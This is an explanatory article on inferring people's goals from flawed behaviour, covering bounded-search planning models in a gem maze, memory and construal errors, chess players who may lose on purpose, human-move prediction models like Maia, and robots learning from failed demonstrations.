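A person can understand a situation correctly and still fail because they stopped planning too soon. Someone who locks themselves out of the house knows that the door locks and the keys are on the table, but did not think far enough ahead when leaving.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study this kind of failure with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A character walks through a maze to pick up a red, yellow or blue gem, and locked doors may block the way. Each key can be used only once. Suppose the blue gem is behind two doors and the character has one key, which would also open a storeroom containing two more keys. The character should open the storeroom first. If it opens the first door to the gem instead, it will get stuck in front of the second.

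### Why noise is a poor explanation

Most people watching this would conclude that the character wanted the blue gem, since there was little other reason to open that door. An observer who assumes full planning plus random errors would conclude that the character did not want it. The Boltzmann formula scores an action by the best route that remains after it, and once the key is gone, no route leads to the blue gem. If every step subtracts one point until the character has the gem, the character loses points forever, so opening the door has a value of minus infinity and a probability of zero.

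A modeller can avoid the zero by counting only the first 100 steps, but this does not help much. If the route through the storeroom takes 20 steps, opening the wrong door is 80 points worse. With a β of 1, a character who wants the blue gem would open the wrong door less than once in 10³⁴ times. Even with a β of 0.125, which makes behaviour very erratic, the odds against it are about 22,000 to 1.

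Another option is to discount the future, for example by making a gem worth 10 per cent less for every step it takes to reach. A gem 20 steps away is then worth 12 per cent of its full value, so losing it for good looks like a small error. But the observer also learns little from what the character does far from a gem. A step towards a gem five steps away raises that gem's value about five times as much as a step towards one 20 steps away, so the observer tends to favour whichever gem is nearest.

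### Planning, acting and planning again

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the imperfection in the planning instead of the action. Their character works as follows:

1. It draws a search budget at random, which is the number of states it will consider.
2. It searches for a route to its goal until it finds one or the budget runs out.
3. If the budget runs out, it settles for a partial plan that leads to the last state it considered.
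4. It follows the plan. When the plan ends, or something happens that the plan did not cover, it goes back to the first step.

The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. After each state, the planner either continues, with probability q, or counts a failure, and it gives up after r failures. With r at 2, it considers an average of 38 states when q is 0.95 and 8 when q is 0.8.

The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* gives each state s a score:

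f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to the state, and h(s), called a *heuristic*, estimates the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always considers the state with the lowest score, f(s), next. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so it usually picks one with a low score. When γ is 0.5, a state whose score is 1 higher than the best is 14 per cent as likely as the best one to come next.

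In the maze, the heuristic is the distance to the gem, ignoring locked doors. The squares behind the first door look promising because they are closer to the blue gem. If the budget runs out there, the character plans to open the door without realizing that it will then get stuck. With a larger budget, the character would have searched as far as the second door, found no way through, and considered routes that collect more keys. The character knows the rules in both cases. Under this model, someone who wants the blue gem could easily open the wrong door.

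### Keeping a set of guesses

To infer the goal exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the character might have made at every step, and there are far too many. *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, the algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, instead keeps a limited set of guesses, called *particles*. Each particle consists of a goal and a plan for reaching it, and has a weight that shows how well it has predicted the character's movements.

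The algorithm starts with several guesses for each goal. Whenever the character moves, the algorithm extends any guessed plan that has run out, using the same kind of limited search that the character is assumed to use. It then compares each guess's prediction with what happened. It allows for some error in the observations, but a guess that puts the character one square away from its real position still keeps only about 1/3,000 of its weight. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that include it, divided by the total weight of all the guesses.

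For example, suppose there are ten equally weighted guesses at the character's plan for reaching each gem, and the character turns towards a door. If five of the plans for the blue gem, one for the yellow gem and none for the red gem predicted the turn, the probability that the character wants the blue gem is about five in six, or 83 per cent.

After a while, a few guesses may hold nearly all the weight. The algorithm then drops most of the light ones and copies the heavy ones. This risks discarding the right goal too early, so a further stage, *rejuvenation*, proposes changes to the guesses. It may propose a goal close to the character's current position, or find roughly where a plan stopped matching the character's movements and plan again from there. The algorithm uses a standard statistical rule to accept or reject each change.

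The algorithm saves computation because it never has to find a complete solution for every goal. It extends plans only as far as a character with a limited planning budget would, and at any given step most plans don't need extending.

As in the basic model, the observer needs a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes this requirement in a task where the character spells words with blocks. When the character puts an "i" on an "n", for instance, the observer adds "pink" to the candidates. This version also lets the character deviate from its plan, by applying the Boltzmann formula to the values its limited search has found so far.

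### A failed attempt, step by step

In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the character wants the blue gem but fails to get it. When the character picks up its first key, Sequential Inverse Plan Search still treats all three gems as possible goals. The character then walks past the door to the red gem, and the algorithm rules out red. At step 19, the character ignores two keys at the bottom of the maze and turns towards the first door guarding the blue gem, and the algorithm now rates blue as the most likely goal. At step 21, the character uses its only key on that door and can no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still rates blue as the most likely goal.

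The algorithm considers short-sighted plans, so the error does not make blue less likely to be the goal. A plan to reach the squares behind the door predicts both the turn and the use of the key.

The researchers gave the same moves to two other methods. One was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann planner and discounting. It assigned increasing probability to the red gem, which was the quickest to reach. That probability fell slightly when the character took a different route, but red was still the most probable goal after the character had used the key. The probabilities then stopped changing, because no gem was within reach and no move was better than another.

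The other was *plan recognition*, which compares the shortest route to each goal from the start with the shortest route that begins with the moves the character has made. The more steps the character has wasted on the way to a goal, the less probable that goal is:

P(goal | moves) ∝ exp(−β × wasted steps)

This method assumes that the character can still reach every goal. It did not raise the probability of blue when the character turned towards the door. When the key was gone, it gave all three gems equal probability, including red, which it had already ruled out. In a second failed attempt, it wrongly inferred that the character had wanted the yellow gem because that gem was still available after the error.

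### Accuracy, speed and agreement with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the methods on larger sets of journeys in Doors, Keys & Gems and three other tasks. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger from one place to another. In Block Words, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker attacks up to ten servers, which gives about 10³⁰ possible states.

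The Boltzmann method had two versions. The ordinary version samples states from the whole task to work out their values. The "informed" version samples only states that appear in the test journeys, which nobody could do when watching someone live. For journeys by characters with limited search budgets, the table shows the percentage in which each method ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

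| Task | Goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, informed | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 (2.3 s) | 92 (0.2 s) | 79 (0.2 s) | 100 (7.7 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 70 (0.9 s) | 33 (133 s) | 75 (6.3 s) | 83 (3.1 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 97 (4.4 s) | 53 (61 s) | 93 (2.1 s) | 100 (39 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 80 (27 s) | 5 (1,040 s) | 100 (5.6 s) | 100 (330 s) |

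The ordinary Boltzmann method works well only in Taxi, which has 125 states. In Intrusion Detection and the gem maze, it does no better than chance. Plan recognition is the most accurate method in every task, but takes between 3 and 12 times as long per step as Sequential Inverse Plan Search. (The Boltzmann methods ran on a different computer and in a different programming language, so their times are less comparable.)

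These results are better evidence of the algorithm's speed than of its ability to interpret failure. Most of the tasks have no irreversible errors, so plan recognition seldom encounters the problem that made it fail in the examples. The researchers also turned off rejuvenation for these tests because it is slow and hard to tune, although they say it is necessary for highly flawed and failed plans.

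The comparison with people is more relevant, but it is small. Observers watched ten journeys in the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the goal every six steps. (There were eight observers according to the paper, but five according to its supplement.) The algorithm's answers correlated with the observers' at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the informed Boltzmann method.

In one journey, the character set off as if for the yellow gem, then turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue one. People switched their guess to blue when it turned back, and so did the algorithm. The Boltzmann method stayed with yellow, because it treats a step back as a fairly likely random error.

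### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper were mainly worried that the algorithm has to know how the character plans. One called the evaluation circular, because the researchers had generated the imperfect journeys with the same planner that the observer assumed. Another pointed out that people may use very different heuristics, or be able to keep only a few options in mind. A third found the planner itself unconvincing, arguing that choosing a distribution with a suitable shape does not explain why people stop searching, and that adding randomness to A* makes it less reliable without making it faster.

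The reviewers also noted that the planner has a perfect model of the maze and that each action has only one possible result. The character can respond to surprises by planning again, but the experiments did not include chance events. The area chair recommended accepting the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on condition that they acknowledge the risk of assuming the wrong planner.

In response, the researchers tested the algorithm on journeys that its assumed planner had not produced. Several reviewers then raised their scores. The table gives the percentage of journeys for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point. Chance is 33 per cent in the maze and 20 per cent in Block Words.

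| Who made the journey | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The planner that the observer assumes | 73 | 87 |
| A planner that considers 8 states on average, not 38 | 53 | 70 |
| A planner with a better heuristic | 90 | – |
| A planner with a much worse heuristic | – | 43 |
| A perfect planner | 80 | 80 |
| A Boltzmann agent | 58 | 82 |
| Five people | 79 | 73 |

The algorithm did fairly well with real people, whose planning method was unknown. This is the best answer to the charge of circularity, though the data come from five people at one university and may not include any failures. According to the supplement, the program recorded people's moves once they had reached the goal, and people could abandon a task if the goal was no longer achievable. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can follow successful human plans, but it probably doesn't show whether the algorithm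 can interpret failed ones.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues kept this planner but added occasional slips and temporary confusion about the goal. They then tested more people to see whether observers make the same distinctions.

In their first experiment, 18 people watched 16 journeys through the gem maze. Some journeys were perfect, and others included false steps, a return trip for a forgotten key or an error that put the gem out of reach. People chose the gem or gems they thought were most likely to be the goal, and earned more money when they gave the right one a higher probability. The full model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements.

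In one journey, the character wanted the red gem but used a key on the first door blocking it without collecting the other keys it needed. As soon as the door opened, people concluded that the character wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The full model made the same inference. The Boltzmann model shifted probability from red to yellow, the only gem the character could still reach without a key.

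The second experiment used Block Words, where the character could also have the wrong spelling in mind. The researchers analysed the answers of 27 people. When the character stacked "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear", and did not change their minds when it took the blocks apart. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to make from "paer". The correlation between the full model's inferences and people's was 0.86.

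The full model had the highest correlation overall in both experiments, but not for every kind of error. When the character took a few false steps in the maze, models that allow only for random actions matched people slightly better. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning errors, probably because the character had to undo only one or two moves. Random noise seems to explain brief errors adequately, but it fails when someone has committed to a bad plan or made an error they cannot undo.

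The researchers chose each model's settings to match the same judgements they used to test it, which could favour the model with the most settings. To check for this, they compared the models across many combinations of settings, and the full model did better in nearly all of them.

People could infer the goal without identifying the error. When asked about the last two journeys they had watched, 81 per cent noticed a mistake in the maze when there was one, and 70 per cent did in Block Words. But they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. They may have inferred the goal using an understanding of error that they could not put into words, or they may have simply picked the goal that the moves came closest to.

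### Effort and competence

Someone who opens the wrong door may have stopped searching too early or searched in the wrong places. The model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separates these explanations. Its search budget represents effort, and its heuristic represents competence at judging which options are promising.

A large search budget and a good heuristic can each make up for the lack of the other. A character that judges states by their distance from the gem will still find the storeroom if it searches long enough, and one whose heuristic counts the keys it will need can find it after a very short search. A character is most likely to choose the wrong door when it has both a small budget and a misleading heuristic.

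A single error does not show whether someone lacked effort or a good heuristic, but their behaviour across several puzzles can. More time or a larger prize should help someone who was not trying hard, provided it leads them to search further. Someone with a poor heuristic will do worst on puzzles where the goal looks close but is hard to reach, and may do well on equally long puzzles where the goal's apparent distance is not misleading. The distinction also affects what help is useful. "Think again before you use that key" may be enough for someone who was careless, while someone with a poor heuristic may need to hear that keys matter more than distance.

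A poor heuristic can also make someone's actions so close to random that their goal is hard to infer, even if the algorithm knows which heuristic they use. The worst one in the robustness tests only counts how many parts of the word are still missing, which gives very little guidance about which block to move. When characters planned with this heuristic, the algorithm identified 37 per cent of their goals if it correctly assumed they were using it, and 43 per cent if it assumed a better one.

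Sequential Inverse Plan Search fixes its heuristic and the distribution of its budgets in advance, so it does not estimate either for a particular person. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer a person's budget together with their goals.

In one example, a traveller prefers an orange star to a blue one, and goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is just as far away but the route is harder to work out, and the traveller goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann formula depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to discover, so it predicts the same choice in both mazes. An observer who uses it has to conclude that the traveller's preferences differ between the mazes or that the choice was a random error. But a traveller who can look only a few moves ahead could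 make both choices while still preferring the orange star.

An observer can estimate the budget without running a separate search for each possible limit. A search that looks 20 moves ahead must first look one move ahead, then two, and so on, so a single run shows what people with each of the 20 limits would do. The observer can then compare these predictions with what the person did.

Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated travellers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the travellers' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining errors to mistakes about how much the travellers valued each exit. So it can be hard to infer what someone wants even when the observer knows almost exactly how far they plan and assumes the same model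 that generated their behaviour.

The method has also produced plausible estimates of real people's planning budgets. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, it inferred that the least successful pairs described colours literally, while more successful pairs sometimes considered what else the description could mean. In chess, the estimated budget rose with players' ratings and with the time they had. But accounting for the budget hardly improved the model's accuracy in identifying which colour a speaker meant, which was 84.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann version.

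### Leaving things out of the plan

People also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she treats all the buildings as obstacles and goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes that she considered every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

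Researchers call such a simplified picture a *construal*. The observer can infer Alice's construal together with her reward function, just as the observer can with a false belief about the dynamics. But the observer can't tell whether Alice doesn't know about the unlocked building or didn't think of it.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea with mazes where some obstacles had easily overlooked passages. A simulated walker who preferred a pink goal but ignored the passages could reach it in only one of three mazes, and went to a yellow goal in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to a preference for yellow. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, using the one maze where the walker could choose between the two goals.

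Seventy of 100 human judges also got this right, compared with at least 98 in each of three easier cases. The joint model's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 and the simpler model's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions had warned the judges that walkers might overlook the passages, so the study does not show whether people would think of this explanation unprompted.

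Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how badly an observer can do by ignoring a person's construal. If the observer learns from the person and then acts in the real world, the loss in total reward is at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D

where R is the largest reward at stake in one step, D is the greatest difference between the real dynamics and the simplified ones, and γ sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the multiplier in front of R and D is 90. When it is 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small oversight can matter a great deal when its consequences last.

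Banerjee and colleagues, in their work on drivers who overlook ice, give a more detailed account of how people decide what to leave out. In their model, a driver weighs how much including an object would improve the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind, which is set at one point per object. A car in the passing lane is worth including because doing so could prevent a crash, but the driver can ignore a car parked on the far side of the road because it doesn't affect the plan. Habits also affect the choice, so someone who has always driven in a warm place may tend to disregard ice.

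To see whether an observer could detect these habits, they simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to estimate each one's tendency to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The estimates were good for ice and cones but not for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so harmful that nearly any driver will take account of one in the way, whatever their habits. An observer may therefore learn least about a person's tendency to overlook the most dangerous obstacles.

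They also tested the method on ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, with simulated drivers controlling one car. The method needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate a driver's habits. It assumes that the observer already knows what the driver wants, and that the driver chooses what to pay attention to once, at the start of a journey, so it does not fit a driver who first notices a hazard such as ice partway through.

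Memory can cause similar errors. Someone looking for a misplaced phone may check several unlikely places because they misremember where they last had it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who chooses well given what they remember, but whose memories fade or change. The person's belief can become less accurate even though the world has not changed and they have seen nothing new.

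The test is a T-shaped maze. The person sees an object in a room at the bottom, walks up the corridor, and has to turn into the arm that matches the object. Someone who has forgotten the object may turn the wrong way while still wanting to get it right. The observer keeps a set of guesses about how quickly the person forgets and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the person currently remembers. Each action the person takes changes the weights of both sets.

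In simulations, Zhu and colleagues recovered the strength of a person's memory from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use the estimate to decide whether to remind someone of what they saw or tell them which way to turn. However, the observer has to know the layout of the maze, the person's goal and the general way their memory fails. The method can therefore explain a wrong turn by someone whose goal is known, but it has not been tested with unknown goals or on real people.

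## Losing at chess without wanting to lose

In Russell's chess example, one of the two players usually loses, "but not on purpose". The loser missed an important continuation because nobody can examine them all.

Russell (2019) gives a similar example from the board game Go in *Human Compatible*. When the former world champion Lee Sedol lost his match against the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. An observer who assumed that Lee always found the best move for his purposes would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell thinks it is more reasonable to infer that Lee wanted to win but could not compute the right move.

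To draw that conclusion, an observer needs some idea of how Lee chooses his moves. People can imagine themselves in his place and use their own minds as a model of his, even if they don't know how their minds work. A machine cannot do this because it is not built like a person. Russell therefore suggests that researchers study the main ways people depart from rationality and learn to infer preferences from behaviour that shows these departures.

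AlphaGo's own goal is also hard to state, because its behavior only partly fits a desire to win. It nearly always loses to a later program, AlphaZero, and it makes mistakes in positions too complicated for it to calculate. When it finds its opponent can force a win, it plays more or less at random. It does not set traps, because it assumes the opponent will play perfectly. Russell points out that a machine designed to give its opponent an exciting game might behave identically. He prefers to describe AlphaGo as the result of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning.

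### When a bad move is suspicious

Suppose an observer sees a chess player make a move that allows the opponent to force a win. Before the move, the observer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the player wanted to lose, perhaps to let a child win or to get a lower rating before a tournament. A player who wants to lose would choose this move 60 per cent of the time. A novice who wants to win would choose it 40 per cent of the time, and an expert who wants to win 2 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

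For the novice, the probability of wanting to lose is now

0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.40) ≈ 0.015

and for the expert it is

0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23

The same move raises the probability that the player wants to lose from 1 to 1.5 per cent for the novice and from 1 to 23 per cent for the expert. Novices often make such moves whether they want to win or lose, so the move is weak evidence of the novice's goal. An expert who wants to lose is 30 times as likely to make it as one who wants to win. Even so, the expert probably made a mistake, because few people want to lose.

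Now suppose the expert has an easy checkmate and plays it. An expert who wants to win would do this 95 per cent of the time, and one who wants to lose 5 per cent of the time, so the probability that this expert wants to lose falls to about 1.6 per cent. An ordinary good move would be weaker evidence, since an expert who wants to lose can play one and still lose later. If such an expert plays a good move 40 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for one who wants to win, one good move lowers the probability only from 23 to 11 per cent.

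| Player | What the observer sees | Probability of wanting to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | One losing move | 1.5% |
| Novice | Two losing moves | 2.2% |
| Expert | One losing move | 23% |
| Expert | Two losing moves | 90% |
| Expert | One losing move, then an easy checkmate | 1.6% |
| Expert | One losing move in a very difficult position | 2.0% |

The last row is for a hypothetical position so difficult that even experts who want to win would choose the losing move 30 per cent of the time. An expert's error in such a position is about as likely to be unintentional as a novice's error in an ordinary one.

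Difficulty also affects people who want to lose, because they have to recognise which moves lose. A novice who wants to lose may not be much more likely to play a losing move than a novice who wants to win. If a novice who wants to lose has a 45 per cent chance of playing a losing move, instead of 60, seeing one such move raises the probability that the novice wants to lose from 1 per cent to only 1.1.

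Repeated observation helps much more with experts than with novices. A novice would have to play 12 losing moves in a row before it became more likely than not that they wanted to lose. With these numbers, each sound move would cancel out one losing move. For an expert, two losing moves are enough, assuming the two errors are independent. If the expert has memorised a faulty opening and plays the same bad move in two games, the observer has seen one mistake twice, as with the woman who kept walking towards a closed shortcut.

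*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of errors in chess, excludes positions where the opponent can already force checkmate, because no move can make them worse. Comparing moves only with perfect play therefore cannot show whether a player in such a position wants to lose. But a player who still wants to win may set a trap. To count the trap as evidence of that goal, an observer has to allow for the player's belief that the opponent can make mistakes.

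### Estimating how far a player searches

To apply this calculation to a real game, an observer needs to know how often a player of a given strength makes a given mistake while trying to win. One way to estimate this is to model how the player searches for a move. The budget method that Jacob and colleagues used to estimate how many moves ahead travellers looked in a maze also works for chess, where the budget is the number of positions the player examines.

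The researchers first trained a neural network on human games to predict which moves people find natural and who is likely to win from a given position. They then used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines one continuation after another and keeps a running estimate of how good each move is. At each step, it explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the continuations searched so far after the move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has explored any move from this position, n is the number of times it has explored this move, and c sets how much weight P gets. The second term is large for moves that look natural but have rarely been searched. As n grows, the estimate depends more on Q.

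Suppose a player can capture a queen, but doing so lets the opponent checkmate three moves later. The capture looks natural, so P is high. A player with a small budget will probably take the queen, while one with a larger budget is more likely to see the checkmate and choose another move, though both want to win. Like Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the method attributes the error to a search that stopped too soon.

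Jacob and colleagues trained the network on about 6 million moves. To study the budgets, they used another dataset of about 75,000 moves, labelled with players' ratings and the time available, and estimated a range of budgets for each group of players. The budgets rose with players' ratings, the time they had, and the strength of their opponents. The trend for opponents is hard to interpret, because online games usually match players of similar strength. A strong opponent may make someone think harder, or may just be a sign that the player is strong too.

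The network alone predicted 42.1 per cent of moves. Adding a search of fixed size raised this to 43.6 per cent, and estimating the search budget for each group raised it to about 44.2. The researchers also kept the search size fixed and varied c, so that players differed in how much they relied on their first impressions. This version was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the one that estimated each group's budget. Prediction accuracy is therefore only slight evidence that weaker players examine fewer positions rather than trust their first impressions too much.

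### Predicting mistakes from a player's rating

Another approach learns people's mistakes directly from their games, without modelling how they think. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained on games from the website Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525. Given a position and the moves leading up to it, each network predicts the move a player in its band will make.

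They first tested whether weakened versions of existing chess programs could do this. They limited how far ahead Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, could search. The limited versions matched 33 to 41 per cent of human moves, and all predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest versions gave the best predictions for players of almost every level. A program can therefore lose as often as a novice without making a novice's mistakes. Versions of another program, Leela, taken from different stages of its training, matched at most 46 per cent of moves and also did not predict players of any one level especially well.

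Maia's best accuracy was about 53 per cent, and each network did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted *blunders*, moves that lower a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, better than Leela did, although blunders were harder to predict than good moves. The researchers trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. One version used only the position, and another also used information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Such a network estimates how difficult a position is for people, which can be quite different from its difficulty for a computer.

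The nine Maia networks learned separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent. They may predict that players at one level will find the right move, that slightly better players will blunder, and that still better players will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of a random sample of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the original Maia.

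*Playing Dumb* (2026) used Maia-2 to collect more than a million positions in which the predicted move is a blunder at the lowest rating, changes to the best move as the rating rises, and does not change back. In these real counterparts of the example with the novice and the expert, the predicted blunder would be expected from a weak player but surprising from a strong one.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games. Allie, one of the models compared, predicts how long a person would think about a move and can search for longer when the predicted time is longer.

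| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These percentages count only the move each model ranks as most likely. To infer a goal, an observer needs the probability of the move the player chose, even if the model ranked it fifth. The models provide these probabilities too.

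Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 correctly predicted 55.4 per cent of players' moves when given the current position and the previous seven, and 54.0 per cent when given only the current one. Earlier positions help because people follow plans and their past moves reveal some of their weaknesses, even though the best move almost always depends only on the current position. The earlier positions improved predictions most for weaker players.

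Better models may not help much with weak players, however. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy for players at low and intermediate levels is reaching a ceiling of around 50 per cent, because their play is simple but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so models have more room to improve. If that is right, a novice's individual moves will remain weak evidence of their goals, while better models could make an expert's moves more informative.

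*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested whether adding calculation improves predictions of very strong players' moves. Maia-3 suggests 16 plausible moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network uses both results to revise the probabilities. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Accuracy improved little for players rated between 2500 and 2800, where most of the fast games had no Stockfish evaluations. The benefit was greatest when Maia-3 favoured a move with a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Carlson takes this as evidence that the players were calculating, and not just recognising familiar patterns.

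The sample above 3000 contains only 105 players. Carlson removed known computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which had made up 76 to 98 per cent of the data at that level. Any remaining players who secretly used a computer would make Stockfish look more useful for predicting people than it is. Carlson did not use Stockfish's evaluations for players below 2500, so the study does not show how much calculation matters for most people.

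Ratings are also only averages. Two players with the same rating may have different weaknesses, and an observer who knew those weaknesses could tell which mistakes were out of character. According to Carlson, an earlier method of adapting Maia to one person needed at least 5,000 of their games. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from a model of similar players instead, and Carlson reports that it needs only about 20.

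### What the models assume about the goal

None of these models can detect whether a player wanted to win. Jacob and colleagues assume that everyone does. If an expert deliberately lost game after game, their method would have to attribute the losses to a small search budget or to chance.

One could extend the method to compare wanting to win with wanting to lose, using the difficulty of the positions as evidence. A player with a small budget who wants to win should do badly mainly in difficult positions and still take an easy checkmate, whereas a player trying to lose should avoid the checkmate. A single rating or error rate would not show this difference.

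Maia and its successors learn which moves people at each level play, without representing what those people want. If some players in the training data lost on purpose, their moves affect the predictions too. In the invented example, experts who want to win choose the losing move 2 per cent of the time, but experts as a whole choose it 2.6 per cent of the time. An observer who mistakenly used the overall figure for experts who want to win would put the probability that the expert wanted to lose at 19 per cent instead of 23. For novices, the two figures are almost the same (40 and 40.2 per cent), so the mistake would hardly matter.

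An observer who used Maia in this way would still not know how many players want to lose or how those players choose their moves, and the calculation needs both. Collecting more ordinary games would not provide this information unless someone knew which players had lost on purpose. Researchers could learn how such players choose their moves by asking players of different strengths to lose and recording what they do, much as Reddy and colleagues gave people tasks with known goals. They might also ask some players to lose without getting caught, since those players would probably avoid obvious blunders.

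Players can also have goals other than winning or losing. Someone may want to practise a new opening, settle for a draw or finish before dinner. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that people in very fast games often care more about not running out of time than about playing good moves, so they left out the fastest games and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This makes the remaining moves easier to predict but also removes some of the games in which an observer would most need to ask what the player was trying to do.

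## Robots that learn from failed demonstrations

A person can also choose the right action but be unable to carry it out. Someone teaching a robot to flip a block onto its end may know what should happen and still push too hard every time. People often teach robots by guiding the arm through a movement by hand. They usually discard the failed attempts, but several methods use them.

### Why imitation copies the failure

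The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a program to do what the demonstrator did in each situation. The training penalises any difference from the demonstration, whether or not the demonstration worked. If a person closes their hand two centimetres short of a cup, a program that imitates them perfectly will do the same. Averaging several attempts helps only if their errors cancel out, which they won't if, for example, every push was too hard.

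Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that such methods can tolerate an occasional mistake if they allow for random errors, but the robot's performance still depends on the demonstrator's.

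### Exploring around failed movements

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) propose that a robot should avoid repeating a person's failed movements. Meltzoff's experiments with toddlers partly inspired them. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), they assume that the person is trying to do the task and to correct each failure. If all the attempts share part of the movement, that part is probably right. Where the attempts differ, they are probably all wrong, and the robot can use the spread between them to choose what else to try.

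The robot's controller gives a speed for each position of the arm. After successful demonstrations, it would use the average speed people chose at that position. After failures, it uses a "donut" distribution, which has a hole where the average would be. In one dimension, with the hole at its deepest, one can write it as

D(v) = 2 N(v; μ, 2s) − N(v; μ, s)

Here v is the speed, μ is the average speed in the failed attempts, and N(v; μ, s) is a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation s. Subtracting the narrow curve from the wide one leaves zero probability at μ and a peak on each side, about 1.9 standard deviations (1.9 × s) away. If the failed pushes averaged 50 centimetres a second and s is 5, the robot will try about 40 or 60.

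Grollman and Billard control the depth of the hole with an exploration parameter, 1 − 1/(1 + V), where V measures how much the attempts vary at a given point. If the attempts agree, V is zero and the robot copies them. As V increases, the parameter approaches one and the hole deepens. After each failure of its own, the robot adds that attempt to the data and tries again.

*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012) tested the method on two tasks. In one, the robot had to knock a foam block upright from below, hard enough to flip it but not so hard that it toppled over. In the other, it had to hit a catapult so that a ball landed in a basket. For each task, the robot started with two failed human attempts. The paper also compared PoWER, an existing method, with a version of its own method that received a score for each attempt. PoWER averages earlier attempts, giving more weight to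 those with higher scores, and adds random variation.

| | Attempts to flip the block | Attempts to hit the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no scores | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with scores | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| PoWER, with scores | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| People | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The two robot methods have similar averages, based on only ten sets of demonstrations for the block and three for the basket. The donut method was more consistent, however. With scores, its standard deviation on the block task was 0.5 attempts, compared with 2.2 for PoWER.

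The donut method did much worse when the robot had more to vary. In a simulated task with four adjustable numbers and only one correct combination, versions of the method often needed hundreds or thousands of tries. The best approach overall ignored the earlier failures and searched near the person's last attempt. With one person's data, this approach took 335 tries, compared with 4,331 and 6,547 for two versions that avoided known failures. Grollman and Billard concluded that people improve as they go, but that their model did not make good use of the earlier attempts.

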